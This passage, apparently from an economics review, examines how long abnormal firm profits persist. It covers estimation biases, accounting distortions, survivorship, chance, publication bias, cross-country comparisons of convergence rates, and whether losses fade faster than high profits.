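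Mundt and colleagues think many researchers find lasting differences in profitability because they mix survivors with shorter-lived firms. Among firms in the data for 10 to 17 years, market share and median return had a partial correlation of 0.32 after allowing for six other characteristics. Among the 498 survivors, the correlation was 0.07 and not statistically significant. Many entrants also make heavy losses, even twenty years after entry. An analyst who pools the two groups could mistake differences among shorter-lived firms for differences among all firms.

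This argument may apply to much research on the sources of profit, but it cannot explain the results of Mueller, Gschwandtner, or Cable and Gschwandtner, because their samples of 602, 85 and 156 companies were all survivors. Mundt and colleagues do not discuss these studies. Mundt and colleagues' own data are also hard to reconcile with the idea that differences vanish after about 25 years. Among firms that were in the data for 26 to 32 years, the correlation between market share and median return was still 0.27.

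### Can both results be right?

Mundt and colleagues do not calculate how large a difference their test would detect. If it would miss a real difference, its failure to reject equality is weak evidence of equality. The test is probably least sensitive to the most stable permanent advantages. A firm that earned close to 13 per cent every year would have very small yearly changes, so the simulations would model it as a firm that drifts slowly around 9.5 per cent. Such a firm can stay above the median for decades by chance.

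The firms' stock market values are another reason for doubt. Tobin's q, which compares the market value of a firm's shares plus its debts with the book value of its assets, had a correlation of 0.62 with median return among the 498 survivors. Investors paid more for each dollar of assets in the more profitable firms, as they would if they expected the differences to last. Mundt and colleagues reply that causation may run the other way, from past profits to share prices. That would explain the correlation without any permanent advantage, but only if investors mistook long runs of luck for a lasting advantage.

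The two sides also test equality differently. Mundt and colleagues examine one firm at a time, while Gschwandtner tests whether all the firms could share one long-run level. A joint test can detect many small differences that don't show up in any single firm's accounts. In a comment on Schohl's *Persistence of Profits in the Long Run*, a study of 283 German corporations, Mueller recommended the joint test as the best and simplest. Mundt and colleagues did not run it on their 498 firms, so their result contradicts Gschwandtner's rejection of equality less directly than it seems to.

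Differences in the data probably matter less. Mundt and colleagues measure profit before interest and tax, and Gschwandtner measures it after both, so a company with large debts looks less profitable in her data. But when she added interest back for 1980–99, her results did not change significantly. Mundt and colleagues also study a more recent period, and competition may have become stronger, but that would not explain why differences persist in her sample up to 1999.

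The more important disagreement is over how to explain a long run of high profits. In Gschwandtner's model, each firm returns quickly to its own level, whereas in the model of Mundt and colleagues, all firms return to the same level, some of them very slowly. In the latter model, the yearly pull towards the median is D/(2σ), where D is the average squared yearly change in the firm's return and σ is the typical distance from the median, 5.8 points. For a firm whose return usually changes by about 2 points a year, the pull is only a third of a point a year. If the firm starts 5 points above the median, it takes about 15 years on average to reach it. For a firm with yearly changes of about 6 points, the pull is 3 points a year, and covering the same distance takes less than two years.

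A company's profits could therefore stay well above the norm for 15 years under either model. Under one, the company has a permanent advantage, while under the other it will eventually lose its lead. Thirty-three years of accounts contain only about two such episodes for a slow-moving firm, which is too few to tell which model fits an individual firm.

Mergers can also bring recorded profit rates together, so even true equality among survivors would not prove that competition had lowered prices or spread better methods. Mueller notes that when a firm with high returns buys one with low returns, or the reverse, the combined rate lies between the two. The buyer also pays for the target's expected abnormal profits, and once it records the purchase price among its assets, the same profits become a more ordinary return on a larger sum. St. Jude Medical earned unusually high returns until Abbott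 Laboratories bought it in 2017. Mundt and colleagues cite this as an example of how the market removes exceptions, but St. Jude may have kept its advantage after it stopped reporting separate accounts.

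## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Like mergers, data errors can change a firm's recorded profit rate while the business itself stays the same. An error that recurs every year at the same firm looks like a lasting advantage or handicap, so it distorts p̂. An error that lasts one year makes profits look more erratic than they are, which lowers λ.

### Assets missing from the accounts

The economic rate of return on an investment is the discount rate at which the present value of its future cash receipts equals its cost. The accounting return on assets can differ from this because the recorded value of assets depends on how accountants spread their cost over their lives. In *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits*, Fisher and McGowan (1983) argued that nobody can infer anything about relative economic profitability from accounting rates of return, let alone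 detect a monopoly.

They supported this with invented firms whose investments all truly earn 15 per cent. In one case, each investment lasts eight years but brings in nothing for the first two, and the accountants write off most of its cost early. The firm's recorded return is 25.9 per cent if it does not grow, 18.1 per cent if it grows by 10 per cent a year, and exactly 15 per cent if it grows by 15 per cent a year. The last figure is correct because recorded profit equals the cash a firm pays out plus the growth of its recorded assets. A firm that grows at its true rate of return reinvests everything and pays out nothing, so its recorded return equals its growth rate under any method of depreciation. Firms that grow more slowly than this tend to look more profitable than they are, and firms that grow faster tend to look less profitable than they are.

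Leaving research and brands off the balance sheet can produce errors just as large. Suppose a firm has $100 million of recorded assets, makes a profit of $12 million, and spends $10 million a year on research that stays useful for ten years. After a decade, it owns about $50 million of partly used-up research, none of it on its balance sheet. Counting that research as an asset would not change the profit, because the firm would deduct $10 million a year for old research wearing out instead of $10 million for new research. But assets would rise to $150 million, and the return would fall from 12 to 8 per cent. If the norm is 8 per cent, the firm's entire abnormal profit comes from the missing asset, and p̂ is too high.

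Long and Ravenscraft (1983), in *The Usefulness of Accounting Profit Data*, replied that such examples are extreme. Fisher and McGowan had based their true return of 15 per cent on American manufacturers' average return on shareholders' equity, whereas the return on total assets was 7.8 per cent. With 7.8 per cent as the true return, the largest error in the example falls from 10.9 to 3.9 points, and to 1.8 points if the accountants write off the same amount each year, as large manufacturers did for about 80 per cent of their assets in 1975. Long and Ravenscraft also cite a 1971 study by Stauffer, who estimated true returns for nine industries with heavy research, advertising or long-lived assets. Even there, the correlation between accounting and true returns was .79, although the gap was large in a few industries such as pharmaceuticals.

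Long and Ravenscraft were mainly defending research on whether concentrated industries earn higher profits. Random errors in profit rates would weaken that relationship, so they cannot explain why researchers find one. This defence does not carry over to persistence, because a research-heavy firm's error has the same sign every year rather than varying randomly. Fisher and McGowan's criticism therefore damages claims about permanent gaps more than it damages estimates of λ.

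Other measures of profitability have similar faults. Long and Ravenscraft preferred profit as a share of sales, but *On the Misuse of the Profits-Sales Ratio to Infer Monopoly Power* (Fisher, 1987) showed that this ratio also depends on how accountants value capital, and that the error can be large. *Accounting Rates Of Return As Proxies For The Economic Rate Of Return* (Elmendorf) used Tobin's q as a proxy for the true return and concluded that accounting returns are biased. But if q uses the book value of assets, it leaves out the same research and brands. That omission also weakens the earlier argument from the stock market values of the 498 survivors, since missing assets would raise both q and the recorded return.

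Even perfect accounts would measure the average return on everything a firm owns. Long and Ravenscraft point out that every firm, monopolist or not, keeps investing until its last project earns only the cost of capital. A firm can therefore have a high average return for decades even when a new factory would earn no more than that cost.

### The norm and risk

 

*The Proper Measure of Profits for Assessing Market Power* (2023) divides the calculation of economic profit into four steps: identifying the firm's investments, identifying their returns, calculating a rate of return and measuring the normal rate. The usual shortcut for the last step is to use the average profit rate of other firms. Cowling and Mueller (1978) objected to this shortcut in earlier estimates of the cost of monopoly, because the average already includes some monopoly profit. If the average is 2 points above the competitive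 rate, every firm's p̂ is 2 points too low. The differences between firms stay the same, and so does λ, provided the gap is constant over time.

The choice between mean and median matters when a few firms make huge losses. If nine firms earn 8 per cent and a tenth loses 40 per cent, the mean is 3.2 per cent and the median is 8. Measured against the mean, the nine ordinary firms each have abnormal profits of 4.8 percentage points. Puziak measured firms against their industry's average. Canarella and colleagues did much the same, and acknowledge that this makes finding convergence more likely.

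The alternative is to estimate each firm's own cost of capital. Levonian (1994), in *The Persistence of Bank Profits*, did this for American banks and inferred from share prices how long investors expected abnormal profits to last. Suppose that investors require 10 cents a year on each dollar of a bank's capital and the bank earns 14. If the extra 4 cents last for ever and the bank does not grow, they add 40 cents to the value of each dollar of capital. If the extra 4 cents instead halve every year, to 2 cents next year, 1 cent the year after and so on, they add only about 3 cents. Levonian found that investors expected bank profits to converge, but more slowly than studies of other industries had found. His method does not require a long series of accounts, but it assumes that investors' forecasts are right on average.

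A firm-specific norm should also remove differences that merely compensate investors for risk. These differences are probably too small to explain gaps that last for decades. In *Long-term discount rates do not vary across firms*, Keloharju, Linnainmaa and Nyberg (2020) found no lasting differences in expected returns between stocks, and argued that even negligible differences would have been easy to detect. Their results fit models in which a firm's risk changes over time, so a firm that is risky today may not be risky in twenty years.

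### Firms that disappear

Studying only survivors can make low profits look temporary. Imagine 100 firms whose profit rates start 5 points below the norm. Half recover, and the other half stay at that level until they close. A sample of survivors contains only the 50 that recovered, so it shows complete convergence and none of the closures.

Counting only the firms that survive also makes erratic firms look more profitable than they are, as *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* explains. Suppose that some firms earn a steady 8 per cent, others are equally likely to earn 0 or 16 per cent, and any firm that earns less than 4 per cent closes. After one year, the surviving erratic firms have all earned 16 per cent, although the expected return was 8 per cent for both groups.

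How studying only surviving firms affects λ depends on which firms leave. Gschwandtner found a higher average λ among survivors than among firms that left, so in her data a sample of survivors overstates how slowly temporary deviations fade. Including firms that later disappeared reduces the bias, but a firm that closed after three years leaves too little data to estimate its own λ.

### Too few years

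Short series bias λ downwards. The regression estimates a firm's long-run level from the same few years in which it measures movement around that level. If a firm spends ten years above its true long-run level, the regression treats the average of those ten years as the long-run level. Profits cross that average often, so they seem to return to it quickly.

For a regression on one firm's accounts over *T* years, the bias in λ is approximately

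$$-\frac{1+3\lambda}{T}$$

For a panel of many firms with fixed effects, it is approximately

$$-\frac{1+\lambda}{T-1}$$

With a true λ of 0.5 and 20 years of data, these come to about −0.13 and −0.08, so the expected estimates are about 0.37 and 0.42. With ten years, they are 0.25 and 0.33. Averaging over hundreds of firms does not help, because the error has the same sign at every firm.

The median of the averages that Wiberg collected was 0.425. If it came from separate regressions on 20 years of data, correcting for the short-series bias would raise it to about 0.56 and the half-life from 0.8 to 1.2 years. With ten years of data, the corrected value would be 0.75 and the half-life 2.4 years. Short series could therefore make convergence look several times faster than it is. Even the corrected half-lives, though, are short compared with the decades for which some firms earn above-normal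 profits. Researchers can subtract the estimated bias, as Stierwald did, or use GMM.

### Dropping firms that fail a unit-root test

Dropping series that might have a unit root, as Gschwandtner did, can lower the average λ considerably. Suppose half of all firms have a λ of 0.3 and half a λ of 0.8, and the test keeps 90 per cent of the first group but only 20 per cent of the second. The average λ is 0.55 among all firms but 0.39 among those kept. Reporting results with and without the dropped firms shows how much their exclusion changes the estimate.

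Testing many firms together increases statistical power, but the usual tests assume that firms' profits move independently. A recession or a change in interest rates affects many firms at once, so 500 firms provide less information than 500 independent cases. Canarella and colleagues tested American listed companies in ten sectors from 2001 to 2010. The usual tests strongly favoured a return to the mean, but a test that allows for common shocks could not rule out unit roots in some sectors.

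Such tests are weak with only ten years of data, and Canarella and colleagues advise caution. They also say that an industry whose profits took 50 years to reach the competitive rate would not be competitive in any practical sense.

### Noisy and smoothed profits

A lawsuit settled in December instead of January can move profit from one year's accounts to the next. Random errors of this kind lower the estimate of λ. If they make up a quarter of the variation in a firm's recorded profits, the estimate will be 0.45 when the true λ is 0.6.

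Managers may also smooth profits deliberately by holding back some income in good years and releasing it later, which raises λ. Suppose a firm's abnormal profit is pure luck, unrelated from one year to the next, and its managers report half of each surprise in the year it occurs and half the next year. A windfall of 10 points then appears as 5 this year and 5 next year. A regression on a long series of these accounts would give a λ of 0.5, even though the firm's true abnormal profit doesn't persist.

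The two distortions work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from λ alone which is larger. Comparing profits several years apart helps, because the smoothing in this example affects only neighbouring years. In an AR(1) model with λ = 0.5, a quarter of a deviation remains after two years, whereas the smoothed profits are uncorrelated over that interval. Researchers can also repeat the analysis with cash flow, which is harder to shift between years through accounting choices.

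### How many long winning runs would chance produce?

If a firm's chance of beating the norm were one half every year, independently of the past, only one firm in 1,024 would do so ten years in a row. But luck can accumulate. In a random walk (a series with a unit root), a good year raises the level from which every later year begins. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* notes that, over ten years, a random walk is more likely to stay on one side of its starting point than to spend equal time on each. The probability that it stays above for all ten years is about 18 per cent, against 6 per cent for exactly five years above and five below. Over 50 years, it still has an 8 per cent chance of never falling below its starting point.

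*Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) applies this to competing firms. In its model, firms choose how much to produce, the price depends on their total output, and each firm's costs follow a random walk. Firms that start out identical develop profit differences that last a long time. The more profitable firms really do have lower costs, so the differences are not measurement errors. But those lower costs came from luck, and no permanent trait explains the firms' success.

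Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared companies' actual records of high performance with what chance would produce. According to an article in the Ivey Business Journal, they ranked American listed companies by return on assets in each year from 1966 to 2006, after adjusting for industry, size and other factors. They divided the ranking into tenths and built a transition matrix, which shows the chance of moving from each tenth to any other the next year. A company in the top tenth had a 49 per cent chance of being there again the next year. At that rate, about 29 of every 1,000 top companies would stay for five more years without a break, but fewer than one would stay for ten. They then simulated each company's history 1,000 times, giving all companies in the same tenth the same chances of moving or staying.

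*Business Success Is Mostly Luck And Not Managerial Excellence* (2009) reports figures from an early version of the study. Among 856 companies with 11 years of data, chance alone should put 37 in the top tenth five or more times. In fact 45 were, so any one of them was more likely to be lucky than exceptional. If companies' records are independent, a surplus of eight or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. Across companies of all ages, Henderson and colleagues found more sustained winners than chance predicts, but they could identify very few of them with confidence. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* puts the number identified at fewer than 350 of more than 25,000 companies over 45 years.

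"Chance" here includes some persistence, because a simulated company in the top tenth is far more likely to be there next year than a company in the middle. The study tests whether some companies do better than this common pattern of slow fading would allow, so it is evidence about permanent differences between companies, not about whether high profits last. It probably understates those differences, because any truly exceptional companies in the data raised the 49 per cent figure and so made long runs look easier to achieve by luck.

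A longer run of good years is not always much better evidence of a firm's ability. *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (Denrell, Fang and Zhao, 2013) considers markets in which capability and cumulative advantage both affect results. Where early success makes later success easier, for example by attracting customers, each further good year is weaker evidence of the firm's ability.

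Luck also affects estimates of p̂. Suppose that all firms have the same long-run level, a λ of 0.5 and yearly shocks of typically 5 points. After 20 years, their estimated long-run levels would typically differ from the true one by about 2 points. Luck on this scale is too small to explain all the estimated differences between firms. Among Gschwandtner's 85 survivors, a test at the 5 per cent level should find about four firms whose long-run profits differ from the norm by chance, and she found 33. But the figure of four assumes that profits return quickly to a fixed level. If they drift like a random walk, chance could produce many more.

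### Publication bias

Journals may prefer striking results, in which case even an accurate summary of the published literature would be distorted. Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, checked for this bias with a meta-regression of 36 papers on profit persistence, which treats each published estimate as one observation and relates it to features of the study it came from. If imprecise studies report higher values of λ than precise ones, a likely reason is that researchers or journals left out imprecise studies with low values.

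Hirsch calls the degree of persistence found in the literature "mediocre". He found publication bias towards results that show persistence and contradict the model of perfect competition, so a simple average of published values of λ is probably too high. His abstract gives no corrected value. Short time series could partly hide this bias, because they make estimates less precise and lower, whereas selective publication tends to make the less precise published estimates higher.

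Hirsch also found that estimates vary with the statistical method, the period, and whether the country is developed or developing. A difference in λ between two papers may therefore come from their methods rather than from competition in the markets they cover.

| Problem | Effect on λ | Effect on long-run gaps (p̂) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded research and brands | Small if spending is steady | Too high for firms with many such assets | Add estimates of these assets |
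| Monopoly profit in the norm | None if constant | Too low for every firm by the same amount | Use the cost of capital |
| Industry average as the norm | Depends on how the industry's profits move | Leaves out advantages shared by the industry | Compare with an economy-wide norm |
| Differences in risk | Small | Too wide, probably slightly | Estimate each firm's cost of capital |
| Survivors only | Too high in Gschwandtner's data | Hides firms that stayed unprofitable until they closed | Include firms that disappeared |
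| Short series | Too low | Imprecise | Use longer series, bias correction or GMM |
| Dropping possible unit roots | Too low | Leaves out the slowest firms | Report results with and without them |
| One-year accounting errors | Too low | Small | Compare profits several years apart |
| Earnings smoothing | Too high | Small | Use cash flow or longer intervals |
| Luck | No consistent direction | Estimates too spread out | Simulate identical firms, or test all firms jointly |
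| Publication bias | Too high | Unknown | Meta-regression |

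## Does convergence run faster in some countries than in others?

Most estimates of λ come from studies of a single country. In *Corporate Profitability and the Dynamics of Competition in Emerging Markets*, Glen, Lee and Singh (2002) collected averages for six rich countries and added their own for seven developing ones.

| Country | Firms | Years | Method | Mean λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 551 | 1950–72 | Separate regressions | 0.18 |
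| United States | 12,986 | 1970–89 | Pooled by industry | 0.54 |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 1947–77 | Separate regressions | 0.49 |
| United Kingdom | 243 | 1948–77 | Separate regressions | 0.48 |
| United Kingdom | 335 | 1972–91 | Separate regressions | 0.45 |
| France | 55 | 1965–82 | Separate regressions | 0.41 |
| West Germany | 28 | 1961–81 | Separate regressions | 0.41 |
| West Germany | 299 | 1961–82 | Separate regressions | 0.49 |
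| West Germany | 283 | 1961–81 | By industry, several versions | 0.51 |
| Canada | 129 | 1964–82 | Separate regressions | 0.43 |
| Japan | 376 | 1964–82 | Separate regressions | 0.47 |
| Japan | 357 | 1983–97 | Separate regressions | 0.50–0.59 |
| Zimbabwe | 40 | 1980–95 | Separate regressions | 0.42 |
| Malaysia | 62 | 1980–95 | Separate regressions | 0.35 |
| Jordan | 17 | 1980–95 | Separate regressions | 0.35 |
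| South Korea | 82 | 1980–95 | Separate regressions | 0.32 |
| India | 40 | 1980–95 | Separate regressions | 0.23 |
| Mexico | 39 | 1980–95 | Separate regressions | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 56 | 1980–95 | Separate regressions | 0.01 |

The samples of 51 British, 55 French and 28 West German firms are from Geroski and Jacquemin. The 551 American, 243 British, 129 Canadian and 376 Japanese firms are from country chapters in *The Dynamics of Company Profits* (1990), a collection that Mueller edited. The later Japanese figures are from Maruyama and Odagiri (2002), in *Does the 'persistence of profits' persist?*

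Estimates for one country can differ as much as estimates for different countries. The two American averages imply half-lives of about 5 and 13 months. Profits appear to have persisted much longer in the 376 Japanese firms than in the 551 American ones. But *A Comparative Analysis of Intertemporal Behavior of Profits* (Yamawaki, 1989) compared the same number of Japanese firms with 413 American firms over almost the same years, and the regressions were on average similar.

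### Lower persistence in developing countries

Glen and colleagues studied about 340 firms that were among the 100 largest on their countries' stock markets and had more than ten years of unbroken accounts. The average λ across the seven countries was 0.27, compared with 0.46 in the studies of rich countries. Lasting gaps also seemed rarer. The long-run profit level differed significantly from the norm in about 10 per cent of the firms, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in most of the rich-country samples.

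This surprised them because economists usually think that competition is weak in developing countries, where governments often restrict entry and markets are small and poorly connected. Their main explanation is that entry may still be cheap. Products are often simple, so a newcomer needs to spend less on advertising and patents, money it could not recover if it failed. Fast growth also makes room for new firms, and large conglomerates can move into one industry with money and managers from another.

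Figures on entry support this explanation. Glen and colleagues cite a survey by James Tybout in which new firms captured between a third and 44 per cent of the market over five years in South Korea and Taiwan, but only 10 per cent in the United States. Annual job turnover, the average rate at which firms create and destroy jobs, was 27 per cent in Chile and 31 per cent in Morocco, against 19 per cent in the United States. Glen and colleagues also suggest that governments used price controls against monopolies. This fits the low λ but not the claim about competition, because a price cap can cut a firm's profits without any rival entering the market.

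Short data series explain part of the difference. If the firms in developing countries had 15 years of data and those in rich countries had 20, correcting for the bias would raise the two averages to about 0.42 and 0.60. The developing-country average would still be 30 per cent lower, the same gap that Glen and colleagues report after their own correction. If the developing countries had only 11 years of data, the gap would fall to about 17 per cent.

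Economic volatility is a weaker explanation for the low λ, because larger shocks make the estimate of each firm's λ less precise but don't push it systematically up or down. But volatility could explain why lasting gaps seemed rarer. When profits fluctuate more, a firm's long-run profit level must be further from the norm for a test to detect the difference, and shorter series make detection harder still.

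Noisy accounts would lower λ. To explain the 30 per cent gap that remains after the correction for short series, random errors would have to make up about 30 per cent of the variation in recorded profits in the developing countries and none in the rich ones. Glen and colleagues reply that the largest listed companies probably keep reliable accounts, and that the data for Brazil and Mexico, two of the countries with the highest inflation, are adjusted for it. Yet both are among the three countries with the lowest λ. Brazil's λ of 0.01 means that almost none of the unusual profit or loss in one year carries over to the next, which is hard to believe of any economy. Imperfect inflation adjustment seems a more likely cause than exceptionally strong competition. Without Brazil, the average for the developing countries rises to 0.32.

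Sampling large, listed firms may also affect the results, although many of the rich-country samples consist of large companies too. Alcalde-Fradejas and Ramírez-Alesón found that convergence worked better among large firms than among small and medium-sized firms in six European countries between 2000 and 2012. Profits may therefore persist longer in developing economies as a whole than among their largest companies. In *Persistence and Determinants of Firm Profit in Emerging Markets*, Stephan and Tsapin (2008) studied about 3,000 Ukrainian companies and found moderate persistence and relatively slow adjustment, contrary to the idea that profits fade faster in emerging markets. In *Persistence of firm-level profitability in Turkey*, Yurtoglu (2004) studied 172 of the country's largest manufacturers and found that profits eroded fairly quickly, except at the most profitable firms.

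Even an accurate λ does not show what kind of competition a country has. Return on assets equals profit per dollar of sales multiplied by sales per dollar of assets, and Glen and colleagues estimated the persistence of each part. For sales per dollar of assets, a rough measure of efficiency, λ was 0.18 in Brazil and 0.53 in South Korea. This could mean that inefficient firms caught up with the best ones faster in Brazil, or that well-managed firms were better at staying ahead in South Korea, but Glen and colleagues could not tell which.

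### Competition and reversion in 49 countries

Applying one method to every country removes some of these problems. *Market Competition, Earnings Management, and Persistence in Accounting Profitability Around the World* (Healy, Serafeim and colleagues, 2014) uses the accounts of 48,465 firms in 49 countries from 1997 to 2008. It predicts each firm's return on assets from its size, debts, dividends, stock market value, industry and country, then estimates how much of the gap between the actual and predicted return closes in the following year. On average, 26 per cent of the gap closed, which is much slower than most values of λ in the table above imply. One likely reason is that the prediction misses many lasting advantages, such as good management, so some of the gap never closes.

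The measure of product-market competition is an index based largely on business executives' opinions about protectionism, subsidies and how easy it is to start a firm. In the five countries with the most competitive product markets, about 35 per cent of the gap closed each year, against 24 per cent in the five with the least competitive. In the projections, a firm that earns 17 per cent on its assets falls to 5 per cent within four years in the first group and seven in the second. Actual returns fell more slowly. Among firms matched for market share and stock market valuation, the same decline took five to six years in the first group and almost ten in the second.

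Across all 49 countries, a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of product-market competition was associated with abnormal profits reverting 10.9 percentage points faster. Most of this difference comes from firms that earned less than predicted. Healy and colleagues' separate estimates implied an increase of about 16 points for these firms and only 2.5 for firms that earned more than predicted. The smaller effect disappeared once they controlled for national income per person. But a version of the model that skips the separate prediction step gave a coefficient about four times as large for firms that earned more than predicted, so it is uncertain how much faster high profits fade in countries with more competitive product markets.

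The same move up the ranking for capital markets, which reflects how easily firms can raise money and how well the law protects shareholders, was associated with reversion 3.4 points faster. Where labour markets were more flexible, high profits faded 2.8 points a year faster, perhaps because new rivals could hire more easily, but firms with low profits recovered more slowly. Healy and colleagues suggest that struggling firms in these countries have trouble keeping and attracting the people they need to recover.

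Where earnings management (the use of accounting choices to change reported profits) was common, high profits also faded 3.3 points more slowly and low profits recovered 5.5 points faster. Earnings management cannot easily explain the low persistence in developing countries. Six of the seven countries that Glen and colleagues studied are in this sample, and they score about 20 on the earnings-management index, against 12 for the six rich countries. If this difference already existed in the 1980s, managers' efforts to prolong high profits and smooth their results should have raised λ in the developing countries.

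These are correlations, and Healy and colleagues caution that some other feature of the countries could explain them. The effects were generally weaker for multinationals, which earn much of their income abroad, and this fits the view that national conditions matter. Still, knowing a firm's country helped little with forecasting. When the researchers used data up to 2002 to predict later changes in profitability, adding the competition and earnings-management measures reduced the average error by less than 0.3 percentage points.

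### American and European food processors

Estimates for manufacturing as a whole suggest that profits persist longer in the United States than in Europe. *What drives firm profitability?* (Gschwandtner and Hirsch, 2016) cites GMM estimates of λ between 0.55 and 0.72 for American manufacturers and between 0.32 and 0.45 for those in Belgium, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. These differences between countries may be due to differences in their industries or the sizes of their firms.

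They compared food processors in the United States and Europe. The 125 American companies were all listed and had average assets of $2.5 billion, while the 5,494 European firms averaged $19 million. To make the samples more alike, they used each firm's sales to estimate how likely it was to belong to the American sample, and kept the 1,911 European firms whose probabilities were close to those of American ones. With GMM, λ was 0.29 in the United States and 0.24 in Europe, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ordinary regression reversed the order, with 0.53 for the United States and 0.65 for Europe.

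The standard errors are too large to prove that profits fade equally fast in both places, since the true American λ could be 0.3 higher than the European one or 0.2 lower. Matching firms by size also achieved little, since the remaining European firms had average assets of only $53 million. Before matching, GMM estimates for the five countries already ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Limiting the comparison to one industry, rather than to firms of similar size, therefore removes most of the transatlantic gap.

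### Do different studies rank countries alike?

Eleven countries in the 49-country study also appear in one of two earlier comparisons that applied a single method to several countries. One comparison is by Glen and colleagues. The other, by Gschwandtner and Hirsch, covers European food firms from 1996 to 2008 and fits a separate regression to each firm. The second column below is 1 − λ.

| Country | Gap closed per year, earlier comparison | Gap closed per year, 49-country study |
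|---|---|---|
| *Large listed firms* | | |
| Brazil | 99% | 14% |
| Mexico | 78% | 35% |
| India | 77% | 21% |
| South Korea | 68% | 38% |
| Jordan | 65% | 37% |
| Malaysia | 65% | 37% |
| *Food firms* | | |
| Belgium | 94% | 17% |
| Italy | 86% | 17% |
| France | 81% | 22% |
| Spain | 80% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 77% | 30% |

The two studies rank the countries in nearly opposite order. Of the six developing countries, Brazil, Mexico and India have the fastest convergence in one study and the slowest in the other. Among the European countries, the United Kingdom is slowest in one and fastest in the other. With so few countries, the reversal may be chance, and the studies cover different periods or different industries. But if convergence were consistently faster in some countries than in others, the two columns should agree at least roughly.

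Japan's speed of convergence relative to the United States also differs between studies. Yamawaki had found similar speeds in the two countries, but in the 49-country study 15 per cent of the gap closed each year in Japan, against 34 per cent in the United States. Competition may have weakened in Japan relative to the United States between the two periods, but accounting may be part of the reason, because Japan scores 20.5 on the earnings-management index and the United States 2.

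The contrast between rich and developing countries also shrinks. Although Hirsch linked persistence to a country's level of development, the share of the gap closed each year in the 49-country study averages 30 per cent for the six developing countries in the table and 27 per cent for the six rich countries that Glen and colleagues used for comparison. This difference is too small to show that profits fade faster in developing countries, but it doesn't support the older assumption that they fade more slowly there.

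## Do losses last as long as high profits?

Most of the estimates so far use a single λ for each firm or country, which assumes that a firm 5 points below the norm recovers as quickly as a firm 5 points above it declines. Researchers have paid less attention to firms with low profits because, as Benito (2001) explains in *'Oscillate Wildly'*, economists worried about market power and so concentrated on companies with high returns. Benito wrote for the Bank of England, which was concerned with financial stability. The weakest companies matter most for stability, because a company whose profits stay low may not survive another shock.

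A firm can earn abnormally low profits without making a loss. If the norm is 8 per cent, a firm that earns 5 per cent has negative abnormal profit, but it can pay its bills and no creditor can force it to close. A firm that loses 5 per cent of its assets every year will run out of money unless it recovers or someone keeps financing it.

### How high and low profits end

Before rivals can erode a firm's high profits, they have to notice them, judge whether the firm was lucky or skilful, and work out how to copy it. Levonian pointed out that the firm may hide the information they need, and that it will pay to protect its lead as long as that is worth more than it costs. The managers of a firm with low profits want to raise them, and often know the cause, since it may be their own failed product or oversized factory. They can cut costs or close the factory. If they don't, another company may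 buy the firm and do it for them, or the firm may close. Levonian therefore expected low profits to return to normal sooner than high ones.

He also cites a study by Neumark and Sharpe of the interest that banks paid to depositors. Banks in concentrated markets were more likely than other banks to cut what they paid when market interest rates fell, and less likely to raise it when market rates rose. These banks responded faster to changes that threatened their margins than to changes that widened them.

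Other forces prolong low profits. Suppose a factory cost $100 million to build, could be sold for $20 million, and earns $4 million a year, a return of only 4 per cent on what it cost. If other investments return 8 per cent, the $20 million would earn just $1.6 million a year elsewhere, so the owner does better to keep the factory running until it wears out. A newcomer would need to spend $100 million and would want at least $8 million a year. While the factory earns between $1.6 million and $8 million a year, nobody has a reason to enter or leave.

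Lenders can also keep a weak firm going. A bank that calls in a bad loan has to record the loss at once, but if it extends the loan, it can postpone the loss and hope the firm recovers. Governments sometimes subsidise large employers to save jobs.

### Separate speeds above and below the norm

To compare the two sides, researchers can give the autoregressive model two persistence coefficients:

$$\pi_t = \alpha + \lambda^{+}\pi^{+}_{t-1} + \lambda^{-}\pi^{-}_{t-1} + \mu_t$$

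Here π⁺ is last year's abnormal profit if it was positive, π⁻ is last year's abnormal profit if it was negative, and each is zero otherwise. If λ⁺ is larger than λ⁻, high profits return to normal more slowly than low ones.

In *Profit persistence revisited*, McMillan and Wohar (2011) let persistence differ in this way for 57 British firms between 1980 and 2007. They wanted to separate the effect of entry, which erodes high profits, from the effect of exit. But λ⁻ measures how quickly the remaining firms recover. It cannot measure exit directly, because a firm that closes has no profit the following year, so its closure adds nothing to the regression.

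Benito studied 2,129 companies from 1975 to 1998. His results suggest that competition eliminates high returns more slowly than low ones, and that earlier studies probably understated how long high profits last because they used a single coefficient for both. For example, if λ is really 0.8 above the norm and 0.4 below it, a single estimate might be about 0.6, which would imply that 8 per cent of any gap remains after five years. The true figures would be 33 per cent for a firm with high profits and 1 per cent for a firm with low profits.

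Mueller's 1986 book contains a smaller difference in the same direction. According to Levonian, its results imply that the 100 most profitable companies lost 43 per cent of a temporary deviation each year, and the 100 least profitable lost 55 per cent. The half-lives are about 1.2 and 0.9 years.

*Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (Fama and French, 2000) estimated that profitability moves about 38 per cent of the way back to its mean each year, which corresponds to a λ of 0.62. The sample covered more than 2,000 American firms over 32 years, according to *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns* (Gschwandtner and Hauser, 2013). Profitability returned faster from below the mean than from above, and faster when it was further from the mean in either direction.

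Gschwandtner and Hauser say that this λ of 0.62 agrees well with a British study in which about 60 per cent of companies' abnormal profits did not erode. The two numbers are not comparable, because λ is the share of a gap that remains after a year, while the British figure is the share of companies whose gaps do not close.

Faster reversion from extreme values fits the factory example, since a small gap gives firms no reason to enter or leave. Levonian adds that large excess profits are easier to notice and more likely to repay the cost of entry, while a firm far below the norm has more to gain from quick reform. But the finding conflicts with the forecasting model of Mundt and colleagues, in which the pull towards the norm does not grow with distance, so large gaps close by a smaller fraction each year. Their sample consisted of companies that lasted from 1980 to 2016, whereas Fama and French's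 broader sample probably included more firms with a single disastrous year, which would make extreme values look short-lived.

### What investors expected of American banks

Levonian's study of banks avoids some of the problems of using one year's accounts to decide which firms are unprofitable. He compared each bank's stock market value with the book value of its shareholders' capital. In his model, a market value below book value means investors expect the bank to earn less than its cost of capital. He used this comparison to divide the banks into two groups at twelve dates from June 1986 to December 1991, and inferred from share prices how fast investors expected each group's abnormal profits to disappear.

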